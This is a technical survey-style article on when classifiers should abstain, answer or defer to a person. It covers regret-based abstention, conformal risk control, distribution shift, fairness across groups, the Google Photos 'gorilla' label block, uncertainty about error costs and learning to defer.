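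An ordinary network outputs a single set of probabilities and doesn't distinguish between these cases. For the hairless cat, it may even output 1% for "cat". Bayesian methods instead average the probabilities from many models that fit the training data. This usually takes too much computation for a neural network, so a common approximation is to train several networks and see how much they disagree.

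Suppose that all plausible models give the blurred animal a 20% chance of being a cat. For the hairless animal, half of the models give 0% and half give 40%. If the app must answer, its best label is "cat" in both cases, with an expected cost of 0.8. The part of this cost due to a lack of data is the part that a system using the true probability would avoid. Such a system couldn't do better on the blurred animal. On the hairless one, it would answer "dog" at no cost if the probability was 0%, and "cat" at an expected cost of 0.6 if it was 40%.

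| | Blurred animal | Hairless animal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the app's best label | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost if the true probability were known | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Difference (regret) | 0 | 0.5 |

### Abstaining when the data are too few

In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) base a rule for abstaining on this difference. Their predictor abstains if the expected regret exceeds a set cost of abstaining, and otherwise answers. With that cost at 0.3, it would abstain on the hairless animal and label the blurred one "cat". The usual rule would abstain on both, because it compares 0.3 with the full expected cost of 0.8.

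The usual rule is better for an owner choosing a flea treatment. If abstaining costs 0.3, answering "cat" at an expected cost of 0.8 is a mistake, whatever the source of the uncertainty. The epistemic rule makes more sense when abstaining means passing the same photograph to a better-informed system, which might recognise a hairless cat but would do no better with a blurred image.

Franc and Paplham tested the rule only on artificial data. They drew random cubic curves, generated noisy points from each, and compared three ways of deciding where to abstain when predicting new points. They ran 3,000 trials and measured the average regret on the answered points across all levels of coverage. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every size of training set. With few training points, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty came from the lack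 of data. With more points, most of it came from noise, and that rule did worse than the epistemic one. The experiment confirms that the theory works when the prior assumptions are exactly right and success is measured in the way the rule was designed for.

Real images are a harder test. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on datasets in which several people had labelled each image. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 photographs. They treated the share of an image's labels that went to each class as the true probability of that class, so they could calculate the regret directly.

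Many researchers judge such methods by how well they detect images from an unfamiliar source. On CIFAR-10H, a method's rank on that test barely correlated with its rank at identifying regret (0.18 and 0.04 for two kinds of unfamiliar images). This isn't surprising, since the ideal detector of unfamiliar images ignores how serious an error would be, and so would treat a strange fruit and a strange animal alike.

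On the same dataset, the methods ranked almost the same on ordinary abstention as on regret, with a correlation of 0.96. The images with the highest expected loss were mostly also the ones with the highest regret, so distinguishing the two made little practical difference. The distinction mattered on two other datasets, but current methods couldn't make much use of it. Combining a method's estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-offs than using its better single estimate.

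Regret is also not a reliable guide to which examples to label next. On most of the datasets, choosing the images with the highest true regret worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Paplhám and colleagues explain that a new label is useful when it improves the model on many other images, and a strange image may have few others like it. In all their tests, mistaking class A for class B had the same cost as mistaking B for A.

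### Limiting the cost with held-out data

A developer who doesn't trust the app's probabilities can still limit the cost of its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that works with any model, however poor. In the photo app, it could control a threshold t, where the app answers only if the estimated expected cost of its best label is below t:

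1. Set aside n labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. Choose a limit on the average cost of errors per photograph, such as 0.1. An abstention counts as 0.
3. For each possible t, add up the cost of the errors that the app would make on the held-out photographs.
4. Use the largest t that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{total cost on held-out photographs} + B}{n + 1} \le \text{limit}$$

where B is the highest possible cost of a single error, here 10. If no t satisfies the condition, the app always abstains. The expected cost of errors on the next photograph is then at most 0.1.

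The proof starts by adding the new photograph, with its true label, to the held-out ones and choosing t so that the average cost over all n + 1 is within the limit. If the photographs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, they all have the same expected cost, so the new one's is also within the limit. The developer doesn't know the new photograph's label, so the formula uses the highest possible cost, B, for it. This can only make t stricter, which never adds errors.

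The method needs more held-out photographs when errors cost more. With 1,000 photographs, the total cost of the app's errors on them may be at most 90, which is nine cats called dogs. With 99, the app must make no errors on them, and with fewer it must always abstain. If calling a cat a dog cost 1,000, the developer would need at least 9,999 photographs for the app to answer at all. The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are bad, but the app abstains more often because bad probabilities don't separate risky photographs from safe ones as well.

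Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In one, a system marked growths in images of the gut and was allowed to miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The guarantee applies to the average over many possible held-out sets, so a developer with a single set may exceed the limit. In another task, an image classifier chose how specific its answer should be, much like DARTS. Its average error, measured by distance in the WordNet hierarchy, was 0.0499, and the limit was 0.05.

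The guarantee also applies only to the average cost across classes. If 1% of the photographs show cats, the app can call every cat a dog and still average a cost of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A developer can prevent this by running the procedure on cats alone. Limiting the average cost to 0.1 per cat means the app calls at most 1% of cats "dog". This requires at least 99 held-out photographs of cats, and at one cat per hundred photographs, someone would have to label about 9,900 photographs to find them.

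### Costs that can rise with caution

The proof requires that greater caution never increases the cost. This is true of the cost of errors per photograph, but not when abstaining also has a cost. If the app abstains on a photograph of a dog that it would have labelled correctly, the cost rises from 0 to 0.3.

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing the cost at each threshold with the highest cost at that or any stricter threshold. This is useless for the photo app because the strictest setting always abstains. Every photograph would count as costing at least 0.3, so the developer could never guarantee an average cost below that.

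The average cost on answered photographs, which the bounded-improvement rule of Franc and colleagues limits, can also rise with caution. If an app answers ten photographs and gets one wrong, its error rate is 10%. If it then abstains on two that it had right, the rate rises to 12.5%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a weaker guarantee for this case, assuming that all errors are equally bad. If the target error rate is α, the accuracy on answered cases is at least

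$$1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

To find K, the developer ranks the cases by confidence, removes one case at a time, and records the furthest the threshold moves along the ranking. With 1,000 held-out cases, a target of 10% and an average K of 5, the guarantee is about 0.9 percentage points weaker than the target. This gap is small when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, and larger when the threshold depends heavily on a few cases.

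*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes a single guarantee that covers the cost on answered cases, the share of cases answered, and the overall benefit after subtracting the cost of abstentions. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets one threshold for abstaining and another for how many labels an answer may include, so a system could answer "cat or dog".

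### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones. Suppose the developer calibrates the app on pet owners' photographs, but an animal shelter starts using it. If the ratio of cats to dogs is four times as high at the shelter, the odds of a cat are four times as high for every photograph. An output of 0.02 then corresponds to a true rate of about 0.075, almost the same error as at the start of this section. If the developer knows the new proportions, they can correct the output by multiplying its odds by four.

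The mix of photographs may also change, for example because more of them are blurred, while the probability for each photograph stays the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weights can then restore the guarantee. Each held-out photograph is weighted by how much more common its kind has become, and B is multiplied by the weight of the new photograph. But if the new photograph is of a kind that has become ten times as common, and nearly all of the 1,000 held-out photographs have a weight of about 1, the total cost allowed on them falls from 90 to about 1. The app will therefore abstain on most photographs of that kind until the developer collects more examples.

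Suppose the old and new sources of photographs overlap by 95%, but nobody knows how the data have changed. In the worst case, the average cost can exceed the limit by up to 5% of B, which is 0.5, or five times the limit. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) takes a more practical approach. It keeps checking the labels of randomly chosen recent cases and uses them to bound the current cost of the system's answers, which requires a supply of fresh labels. In engineering, a system may predict a range of values instead of a class. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a range can remain valid after a change but become too wide to be useful, in which case the system should abstain.

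### Groups that abstention helps less

Even when the data stay the same, abstention can help some groups much more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which models learn misleading shortcuts. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who don't have one and may still need a diagnosis.

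As the models abstained more, average accuracy on the answered cases rose on all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst group did not follow the same pattern:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair colour, it fell.
- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, it rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others.
- On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half the cases, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

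The models were often confidently wrong about the group they classified least accurately, so abstaining on low-confidence cases removed few of those errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how confidence is distributed, abstention lowers accuracy for any group on which the model is wrong more than half the time, because the model's most confident answers for that group are the least accurate.

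Results were better for models trained to minimise the loss on the worst group, a method called group DRO. These models started with similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy on the worst group in every dataset. But the method needs training data labelled by group, which developers often don't have.

Rare classes have a similar problem. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, divided the classes in three image datasets into common ones and rare ones, with at most 20 training examples each. They measured the error rate on answered cases in each group and looked for the rule that gives the lowest average of these rates, plus r for each abstention. The best rule abstains when

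$$\max_y \frac{p_y}{s_y} < \sum_y \left(\frac{1}{s_y} - m_y\right) p_y - r$$

where s_y is the share of all inputs that belong to class y's group and get an answer, multiplied by the number of groups. The adjustment m_y is also the same for every class in a group. Unlike Chow's rule, this one uses the probabilities of all the classes, and its threshold varies from image to image. It is also circular, because s_y depends on which images the system answers. Their algorithm therefore starts with a guess, applies the rule, measures the shares and repeats, while trying different values of m_y on held-out data. The model itself needs no retraining.

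The table shows error rates averaged over different levels of abstention. The first figure in each cell is the average of the two groups, and the second is for the worse group. The adjusted rule is designed to help the worse group.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.509 / 0.883 | 0.409 / 0.685 | 0.131 / 0.162 |
| Extra-class loss | 0.483 / 0.785 | 0.526 / 0.784 | 0.200 / 0.246 |
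| Chow's rule, group DRO training | 0.325 / 0.333 | 0.197 / 0.211 | 0.110 / 0.117 |
| Adjusted rule | 0.287 / 0.321 | 0.198 / 0.213 | 0.108 / 0.113 |

The adjusted rule did about as well as group DRO on ImageNet and iNaturalist, and had a lower average on CIFAR-100. It still requires knowing which classes belong to which group, but that is easy when the groups are common and rare classes.

Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that Chow's rule was still the best for the ordinary error rate. Its poor results in the table come partly from the measure, which, like balanced accuracy, gives rare classes extra weight regardless of how much harm the errors cause. A cost matrix could replace those weights with real costs, but it can't fix the problem Jones and colleagues found, where the model assigns a low probability to the error it is making.

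More recent methods, such as multicalibration, try to correct such errors in many overlapping groups at once. Angelopoulos uses another, the 2026 version of risk control, to reduce bias across combinations of race and sex in predictions of reoffending.

Error rates on answered cases also leave out the people who get no answer. If the app labels only one cat in ten and is always right about those, its error rate for cats is zero, but nine cat owners in ten have to identify the animal themselves. Jones and colleagues left the harm from these abstentions, and how fairly they are distributed among groups, to later work.

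## What should a system do when it does not know what its errors cost?

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts and labels people's pictures, had labelled photographs of him and a friend as "gorillas". Both are Black, and the comparison is an old racist insult. Google apologised, and one of its engineers said the company was working on longer-term fixes. More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported a test of the app with 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words.

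The block was still there in May 2023, when The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) repeated the experiment. The app found cats and kangaroos among 44 images but no gorillas, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google has since added a search based on its Gemini models, and Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users can switch back to the older one. It is unclear whether the block applies to the new search.

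### Never using a label

Blocking a label is a form of abstention that applies to every gorilla, however clear the picture, whereas the rules in earlier sections abstain only on doubtful photographs. It has the same effect as assigning an infinite cost to calling a person a gorilla, because a network almost never gives "person" a probability of exactly zero.

Blocking the "gorilla" label inconveniences people who photograph gorillas. Suppose that 100 in every million photographs show gorillas, that leaving one unlabelled costs 0.3, and that calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000. The block then costs 100 × 0.3 = 30 per million photographs. If the unrestricted label is wrongly applied to one person per million photographs, it costs 1,000, so the block is far better. But Google could use the label only when the probability that the photograph shows a person is tiny. If that rule labels 80 of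 the 100 gorillas and mislabels one person per 100 million photographs, it costs 20 × 0.3 + 1,000/100 = 16 per million. The rule is better than the block as long as calling a person a gorilla costs less than 2,400.

However, it would be very hard to show that the rule is that safe, because demonstrating an error rate below one in 100 million with 95% confidence takes about 300 million photographs without an error. The app also has many users, 500 million according to WIRED. If each had 1,000 photographs, even the strict rule would result in 5,000 people being labelled as gorillas. A company that considers this worse than leaving 50 million gorillas unlabelled has a reason to keep the block.

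The block also misleads users, because people who have gorilla pictures see the same "no results" as people who have none. Google Lens, a feature of the app, responded that it was "not seeing this clearly yet" when WIRED showed it a photograph of a gorilla with twin babies. Google's image-labelling service for businesses tagged the same photograph "western gorilla" with a score of 94%, and Google Assistant suggested "mountain gorilla".

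Removing a label also does not make a model better at recognising people, and the next label on its list may be just as insulting. A vaguer label, though often a good compromise, does not help here, because "primate" is biologically correct for a person but hardly less offensive. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* concludes that Google did not solve the problem.

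### Twenty-five million prices

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) treats the incident as a mistake about costs. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers it almost certain that Google's algorithm assigned the same cost to every error. Mistaking a person for a gorilla would have counted no more than mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. In his view, the problem begins when the system posts a label, because that is an action with consequences. He has no objection to a network that only estimates probabilities.

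Writing down the right cost for every possible error would be a huge job. A system with 5,000 classes has 5,000 × 4,999, or about 25 million, pairs of a true class and a wrong answer. At ten seconds per pair, one person working full time would need about 35 years.

Russell instead proposes a system that takes its uncertainty about the costs into account. It might sometimes ask its designer which of two mistakes is worse, such as calling a dog a cat or calling a person an animal. If it were very unsure of the costs, it might refuse to label some images. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) describe this as replacing the uniform cost matrix with a "structured prior distribution" over possible matrices. The system starts with probabilities for different costs, and these can be linked, so if it learns that calling a person a gorilla is terrible, it should also raise its estimate of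 the cost of calling a person a chimpanzee.

This might not have prevented the error in 2015. Russell acknowledges that it is unclear exactly how it happened. Even with the right cost, a system abstains only if it gives "person" a high enough probability. If the error costs 1,000 and abstaining costs 0.3, that probability has to be above 0.03%. A network that was wrongly 99.99% sure of "gorilla" would have given "person" at most 0.01%, so it would still have applied the label.

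### Does uncertainty call for caution?

For a single decision, only the average of the possible costs matters. If the uncertainty about the costs has nothing to do with what the photograph shows, the expected cost of answering i is

$$\sum_j p_j \, \mathbb{E}[C(i,j)]$$

where 𝔼[C(i, j)] is the average cost of that mistake over everything the designer thinks possible. A mistake that costs either 5 or 15, with equal probability, therefore calls for exactly the same decision as one that certainly costs 10. Being unsure of a cost is not in itself a reason to abstain.

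Uncertainty about costs is often a reason to abstain, because most confusions are harmless and a few are disastrous. Suppose all we know is that a certain error costs 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise 1. Its average cost is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99. If abstaining costs 0.3, the app should answer only when the chance of this error is below 0.3/10.99, or about 2.7%. A designer who used the most likely cost, 1, would set the threshold at 30%. The app would then answer on a photograph with a 10% chance of error, at an expected cost of 1.099 instead of the 0.3 for abstaining.

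This average depends heavily on how likely the disaster is, which is the hardest part to estimate:

| Probability that the error costs 1,000 | Average cost | Answer if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 15% |
| 1% | 11.0 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 100.9 | 0.3% |

A designer who distrusts all three rows could assume the worst and treat every error as if it cost 1,000. The threshold would then be 0.03% for every label, and the app would leave most of its slightly doubtful photographs unlabelled, including nearly all the harmless ones.

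### What a question is worth

The better argument for Russell's proposal is that a system that doesn't know its costs can find out. Take the photograph with a 10% chance of error again. Without further information, the app abstains at a cost of 0.3. Now suppose it first asks someone what the error costs. There is a 99% chance that the reply is 1, in which case answering has an expected cost of 0.1 and the app answers. There is a 1% chance that the reply is 1,000, and then the app abstains. The expected cost is

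$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.102$$

The question saves 0.198 on this photograph. The saving differs for other chances of error:

| Chance of error | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost after asking | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| 2.7% | 0.297 | 0.030 | 0.267 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.102 | 0.198 |
| 40% | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

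Asking what an error costs is most useful near the threshold of 2.7%, where answering and abstaining have about the same expected cost. It is useless below 0.03%, where the app would answer even if the error cost 1,000, and above 30%, where it would abstain even if the error cost 1.

A designer's reply about the cost of an error also applies to every later photograph with the same possible confusion. If the designer's time makes a question cost 20, asking costs far more than it saves on one photograph, but the savings cover that cost after about 100 photographs like the one with a 10% chance of error. Asking what a photograph shows usually helps only with that photograph.

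This makes the 25 million pairs more manageable. The cost of calling a teapot a giraffe is irrelevant if the app never has to choose between the two. If each of the 5,000 classes had ten plausible confusions, there would be 50,000 costs to estimate. At ten seconds each, that would take about three and a half weeks of work. The app can start with the pairs that have the largest total saving, which is the saving per photograph multiplied by the expected number of photographs.

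Asking which of two mistakes is worse ranks them, but setting a threshold requires knowing how much worse one is. The designer could instead choose a reference mistake, such as calling an apple an orange, give it a cost of 1, and ask how many of those would be as bad as the mistake in question. Often an exact answer isn't necessary. If abstaining costs 0.3 and the app has a 10% chance of misclassifying a photograph, the decision depends only on whether that error is more than three times as bad as the reference, because 0.3/0.1 = 3.

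All this assumes that the designer suspects a disaster is possible. If the prior puts the cost of every error between 0.5 and 2, the app will have little reason to ask about people and gorillas. A good prior has to allow for extreme costs even where nobody has thought of one. In this case, though, the answer would have been easy to get, because anyone at Google would have known without research that calling a Black man a gorilla is worse than mixing up two terriers.

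Russell makes the same argument about AI systems in general. He expects a machine that is uncertain about its true objective to be more deferential and easier to control. His slides give the example of a robot that lets a person switch it off because it is unsure whether its plan is what the person wants. The photo app suggests a limit to this, because once no reply could change its decision, the app has no reason to ask, even if it is still uncertain.

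### Who can supply the costs?

Experts are the obvious people to ask about physical harm. A vet knows what permethrin does to a cat and how often treatment works, but that knowledge doesn't settle how to weigh the consequences. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on two-class abstention, points out that a wrong diagnosis and a missed one can both cause physical and mental pain, and that their costs are usually both unequal and unknown. An expert may also consider the wrong person's losses. Russell would have the system question Google's designer, who might think first of Google's reputation rather than the harm to the person in the photograph.

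#### Individual users

Users can state their own costs, which is useful when people disagree about them. *Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues, 2022) describes PURE, a privacy assistant that labels a photograph "private" or "public" before its owner shares it online, and hands uncertain cases back to the owner. Each user has a cost matrix, which is used in the training loss. The user also sets a separate limit on how uncertain PURE may be before it hands over the decision.

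For each photograph, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each label. PURE's uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{2}{e_{\text{private}} + e_{\text{public}} + 2}$$

The uncertainty, u, is 1 when there is no evidence. It is 0.2 when there are 8 units of evidence for "private" and none for "public". In training, the user's costs increase the penalty for evidence that favours a costly mistake.

Aycı and colleagues tested two types of user on 5,000 photographs, half of them private. For the first type, both errors cost 1. For the second, which was more sensitive, calling a private photograph public cost 10. The higher cost raised the share of private photographs that PURE recognised from 86% to 91% and lowered the share of public ones from 92% to 89%. For the second type of user, this reduces the total cost per 100 photographs of each kind from 148 to 101. As in many tests of weighting, the baseline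 model did not account for the costs, so moving the decision threshold might have worked as well.

The limit on uncertainty is harder to justify, because it is separate from the costs. The formula gives a photograph with 40 units of evidence for each label an uncertainty of only 0.02, so PURE would label it even though the two labels are equally likely. Training discourages such outputs by penalising evidence for the wrong label, but comparing expected costs directly would be safer.

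The costs also determine how often PURE should hand over a decision. It was right 89% of the time when it labelled everything. When it left the most uncertain quarter to the user, it was right on 95% of the rest. Suppose each handover costs 0.3 and the user is always right. If each error costs 1, labelling 100 photographs costs 11. Handing over a quarter of them leaves 3.75 errors but adds 7.5 for the user's time, for a slightly higher total of 11.25. If each error costs 10, handing over the same quarter lowers the total from 110 to 45.

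The researchers invented both types rather than asking users for their costs. They cite evidence that people are bad at describing what they consider private and don't always act on what they say, which is a reason to learn from behaviour instead. When PURE trained further on photographs that three users had labelled themselves, it handed over 19% to 22% of decisions, down from 30% to 34%. Training on other people's labels had much less effect. But the users' own labels taught PURE what each of them considers private, not how bad it would be to get a particular photograph wrong.

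#### Ratings of mistakes

Another option is to ask a group of people to rate mistakes and use the average ratings for everyone. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (*Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, 2020) showed online workers sample images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each class, the workers rated how reasonable it would be for a system to mistake it for each of the other nine. The researchers kept 46 people's answers and trained a network on the average ratings. It was 91.2% accurate, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary network, and scored much better on a measure based on the ratings.

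That score is weaker evidence than it looks. The method uses the ratings as training targets, much like soft labels, so a network can score better by spreading its probabilities as the raters did, without making fewer bad mistakes.

The larger problem is that Olmo and colleagues' scale measures only how reasonable a mistake seems. A reasonable mistake, such as calling a cat a dog, can still be harmful, and a baffling one, such as calling a dog an aeroplane, usually isn't. Olmo and colleagues do distinguish mistakes that surprise users from those that harm society, and mention people misclassified as primates as an example of the latter.

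Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, found a similar effect of surprise. Their 225 participants saw sentences about what someone wanted in a new laptop or jacket, along with a supposed classifier's guess about which product each sentence described. Three of the classifiers were each 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that fitted both products. Participants considered the first the least accurate and the last the most accurate. A developer who wants users to trust a system should therefore prevent it from making obvious mistakes. But the study measured perceived accuracy, and the mistakes users don't notice can be the most dangerous, since users won't correct them.

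Papenmeier and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a system that found meeting requests in emails. Its users minded missed meetings more than false alarms, although other researchers had argued that people generally mind false alarms more. Ratings collected for one use may therefore be wrong for another, and collecting new ones is expensive. Olmo and colleagues paid each worker $2 to rate 90 pairs. At that price, 46 ratings for each of 25 million pairs would cost about $26 million.

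#### Taxonomies

A category tree covers every pair of categories without anyone having to rate them. Olmo and colleagues use closeness in WordNet as a substitute for their workers' ratings, and other researchers have built training losses from such trees. But a tree can badly underestimate how serious the worst errors are. Rayeed and colleagues use a similarity score for the tree of life that can be applied to the seven main ranks from kingdom to species. People and gorillas belong to the same family, the fifth rank, so their similarity is 2 × 5/14 = 0.71. Cats and dogs share only an order, the fourth rank, and score 0.57. Apples and oranges share only a class, the third, and score 0.43. If confusing less similar pairs is treated as a worse error, calling a person a gorilla counts as the mildest of these three mistakes.

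A developer can correct entries like this by hand, but has to know which ones need correcting, and the tree contains nothing about racism or insecticide. A reasonable compromise is to use the tree for the millions of pairs that probably don't matter, and ask people about every pair in which the true class is "person". With 5,000 classes, there are only 4,999 such pairs.

### Limiting abstentions instead of pricing errors

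If nobody can supply the costs, a designer can try to do without them. An abstention budget removes the need to set a cost for abstaining, but choosing which cases to abstain on still requires the costs of the errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes BA2, a two-class method that uses neither the cost of abstaining nor the costs of errors. The designer sets a separate limit on abstentions for each class, such as at most 10% of cats and 30% of dogs.

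Like Tortorella's rule, BA2 finds two cut-offs on the ROC curve of a score that tends to be higher for cats:

1. Start by abstaining on every animal.
2. Label some of the highest-scoring animals "cat" or some of the lowest-scoring ones "dog", depending on which class is further above its limit.
3. Repeat in small steps until the shares of cats and dogs without a label are both within their limits.

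A tighter limit for cats moves the abstention range towards lower scores, where there are more dogs and fewer cats. The app then answers "dog" only at lower scores than before, so it calls fewer cats dogs. The limits can therefore protect the class that is more dangerous to miss.

Separate limits also keep a system from using most of its abstentions on a rare class. A single budget, such as the one Shekhar and colleagues study, allows this. Guan and colleagues compared BA2 with Pietraszek's budget method on four datasets. The table shows the results for one of them, a shellfish dataset with 335 examples of the rare class and 3,842 of the common one. Pietraszek's method treated both errors as equally costly here. The last column counts only examples that got a label.

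| Limit | Method | Rare class without a label | Common class without a label | Rare class labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Single budget | 30% | 8% | 46% |
| 10% | BA2 | 9% | 10% | 78% |
| 30% | Single budget | 73% | 27% | 26% |
| 30% | BA2 | 28% | 29% | 83% |

The single budget left nearly three quarters of the rare class without a label at the looser limit and mislabelled most of the rest. Much of this came from setting the two error costs equal. When the researchers set the cost of missing the rare class at twice that of a false alarm, the single budget matched BA2 at the 10% limit, labelling 78% of the rare class correctly and leaving 11% without a label. At the 30% limit, the share labelled correctly rose to 73%, still below BA2. A rough guess at the costs therefore removed most of the difference between the single budget and BA2.

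Guan and colleagues also compared total costs, using thousands of randomly drawn sets of costs on four datasets. BA2's total was lower more often than it was higher, compared with a method designed to minimise the total using the known costs. However, BA2's limits in this test were set to the other method's average abstention rates, which depended on those costs. BA2 therefore indirectly used information it is meant to work without, and the test doesn't show how well it works when a designer has to choose the limits without that information.

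Choosing the limits also implicitly sets costs. Suppose the app's scores are accurate probabilities, and the limits lead it to abstain when the probability of a cat is between 0.05 and 0.6. If abstaining costs 0.3, those thresholds are best when calling a cat a dog costs 0.3/0.05 = 6 and calling a dog a cat costs 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A designer who can't name a cost may still be able to judge whether these two figures look right. An owner whose cat has had seizures, for example, would probably say that 6 is too low.

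A limit on abstention can also force a system to answer when it shouldn't. Google's block amounts to an abstention rate of 100% for gorillas. A limit of 30% would have required the app to label at least 70% of them, no matter how many people it also labeled as gorillas.

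## When should a system ask a person instead of guessing or staying silent?

The photo app can ask a person what a particular photograph shows, as well as what an error costs. The expected cost of asking about a photograph is the cost of the question itself plus the average cost of the person's mistakes.

Suppose a question costs 0.2, which covers the person's time and the owner's wait, and the person is wrong 2% of the time whatever the true class. For the blurred animal, which has a 20% chance of being a cat, asking costs

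$$0.2 + 0.02 \times (0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1) = 0.256$$

For the first photograph, asking costs less than abstaining (0.3) or giving the best label (0.8), so the app should ask. The app is equally confident about the second photograph, which shows a fruit that is 80% likely to be an apple. Here, asking costs 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.22 and answering "apple" costs 0.2, so the app should guess.

If p is the probability of a cat, asking about an animal costs 0.22 + 0.18p. Comparing this with the other actions gives four ranges:

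| Probability of cat | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| below 0.022 | "dog" |
| 0.022 to 0.44 | ask |
| 0.44 to 0.7 | abstain |
| above 0.7 | "cat" |

In the third row, the app is very unsure but still shouldn't ask, because the person sometimes calls a cat a dog too, and this costs more on average when the animal is more likely to be a cat. At p = 0.6, the person's mistakes cost 0.128 on average, which brings the total to 0.328. For fruit, the app should ask whenever the probability of an orange is between 22% and 78%, and it never needs to abstain.

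The 2% has to be the person's error rate on the photographs that the app asks about, because someone who gets 98% of all photographs right may do much worse on blurred ones. For the blurred animal, asking is worthwhile only if the person errs less than about 3.6% of the time. But the person may know something that isn't in the photograph. The pet's owner, for example, already knows what kind of animal it is.

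### Learning when to hand over

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, include the person's mistakes in training. Their system learns a classifier together with a rule for when to hand a case to an expert. If the system answers, it pays for the classifier's error. If it hands over, it pays for the expert's error and, where the designer sets one, a price for the question. When every error costs 1 and the price is c, the system should hand over if

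$$\max_j p_j \le P(\text{expert is right} \mid \text{input}) - c$$

Chow's rule compares the classifier's confidence with a fixed threshold. Here the threshold varies with the input, so the system can decide a hard case itself when the expert would probably get it wrong too.

To learn when to hand over, the system uses the same extra-class loss as for abstention, but a training photograph counts as a full example of "hand over" if the expert labelled it correctly, and not at all otherwise. Suppose a photograph has an 80% chance of showing a dog, and the expert is right on 98% of such photographs. The loss is lowest when the outputs are 40% for "dog" and 49% for "hand over", so the system hands over.

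A simpler method is to train two separate models, one that predicts the label and one that predicts whether the expert will be right, and to go with whichever is more confident. This gives the same decisions if the models are perfect, but can do worse if they are limited. Suppose the app's classifier is too small to learn both long-haired and short-haired animals, and the expert always recognises the long-haired ones. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fail at both, while joint training lets it leave the long-haired animals to the expert and become good at the short-haired ones.

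In tests on CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate than the two-model method on average, but the gap was much wider with little data. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the two-model method reached 62.3%.

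They also simulated a more realistic expert by drawing from the human labels in CIFAR-10H:

| | Accuracy | Share of images the person labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Two separate models | 95.1% | 21% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48% |

Joint training was the most accurate, but it asked more than twice as often as the two models. Per 100 images, it made 1.2 fewer errors and asked 28 more questions. If a question is more than about 1/23 as bad as an error, the two models do better overall. The experiment did not penalize questions, and with a realistic penalty both methods would have asked fewer.

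The simulated person was right on 97.8% of horses but only 91.0% of cats. If the photo app's reviewer mistook 9% of cats for dogs, asking about the blurred animal would cost at least 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.09 × 10 = 0.38, which is more than abstaining. Designers therefore need to know how often the reviewer makes the costly mistake, not just the reviewer's overall accuracy.

Handing decisions to a person can also make a system less fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag's classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false-positive rates. A simulated moderator had a gap of 0.03. When the two-model method divided the tweets between the classifier and the moderator, the gap rose to 0.449.

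Later work has moved beyond a single fixed expert. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers several experts under a budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who change over time.
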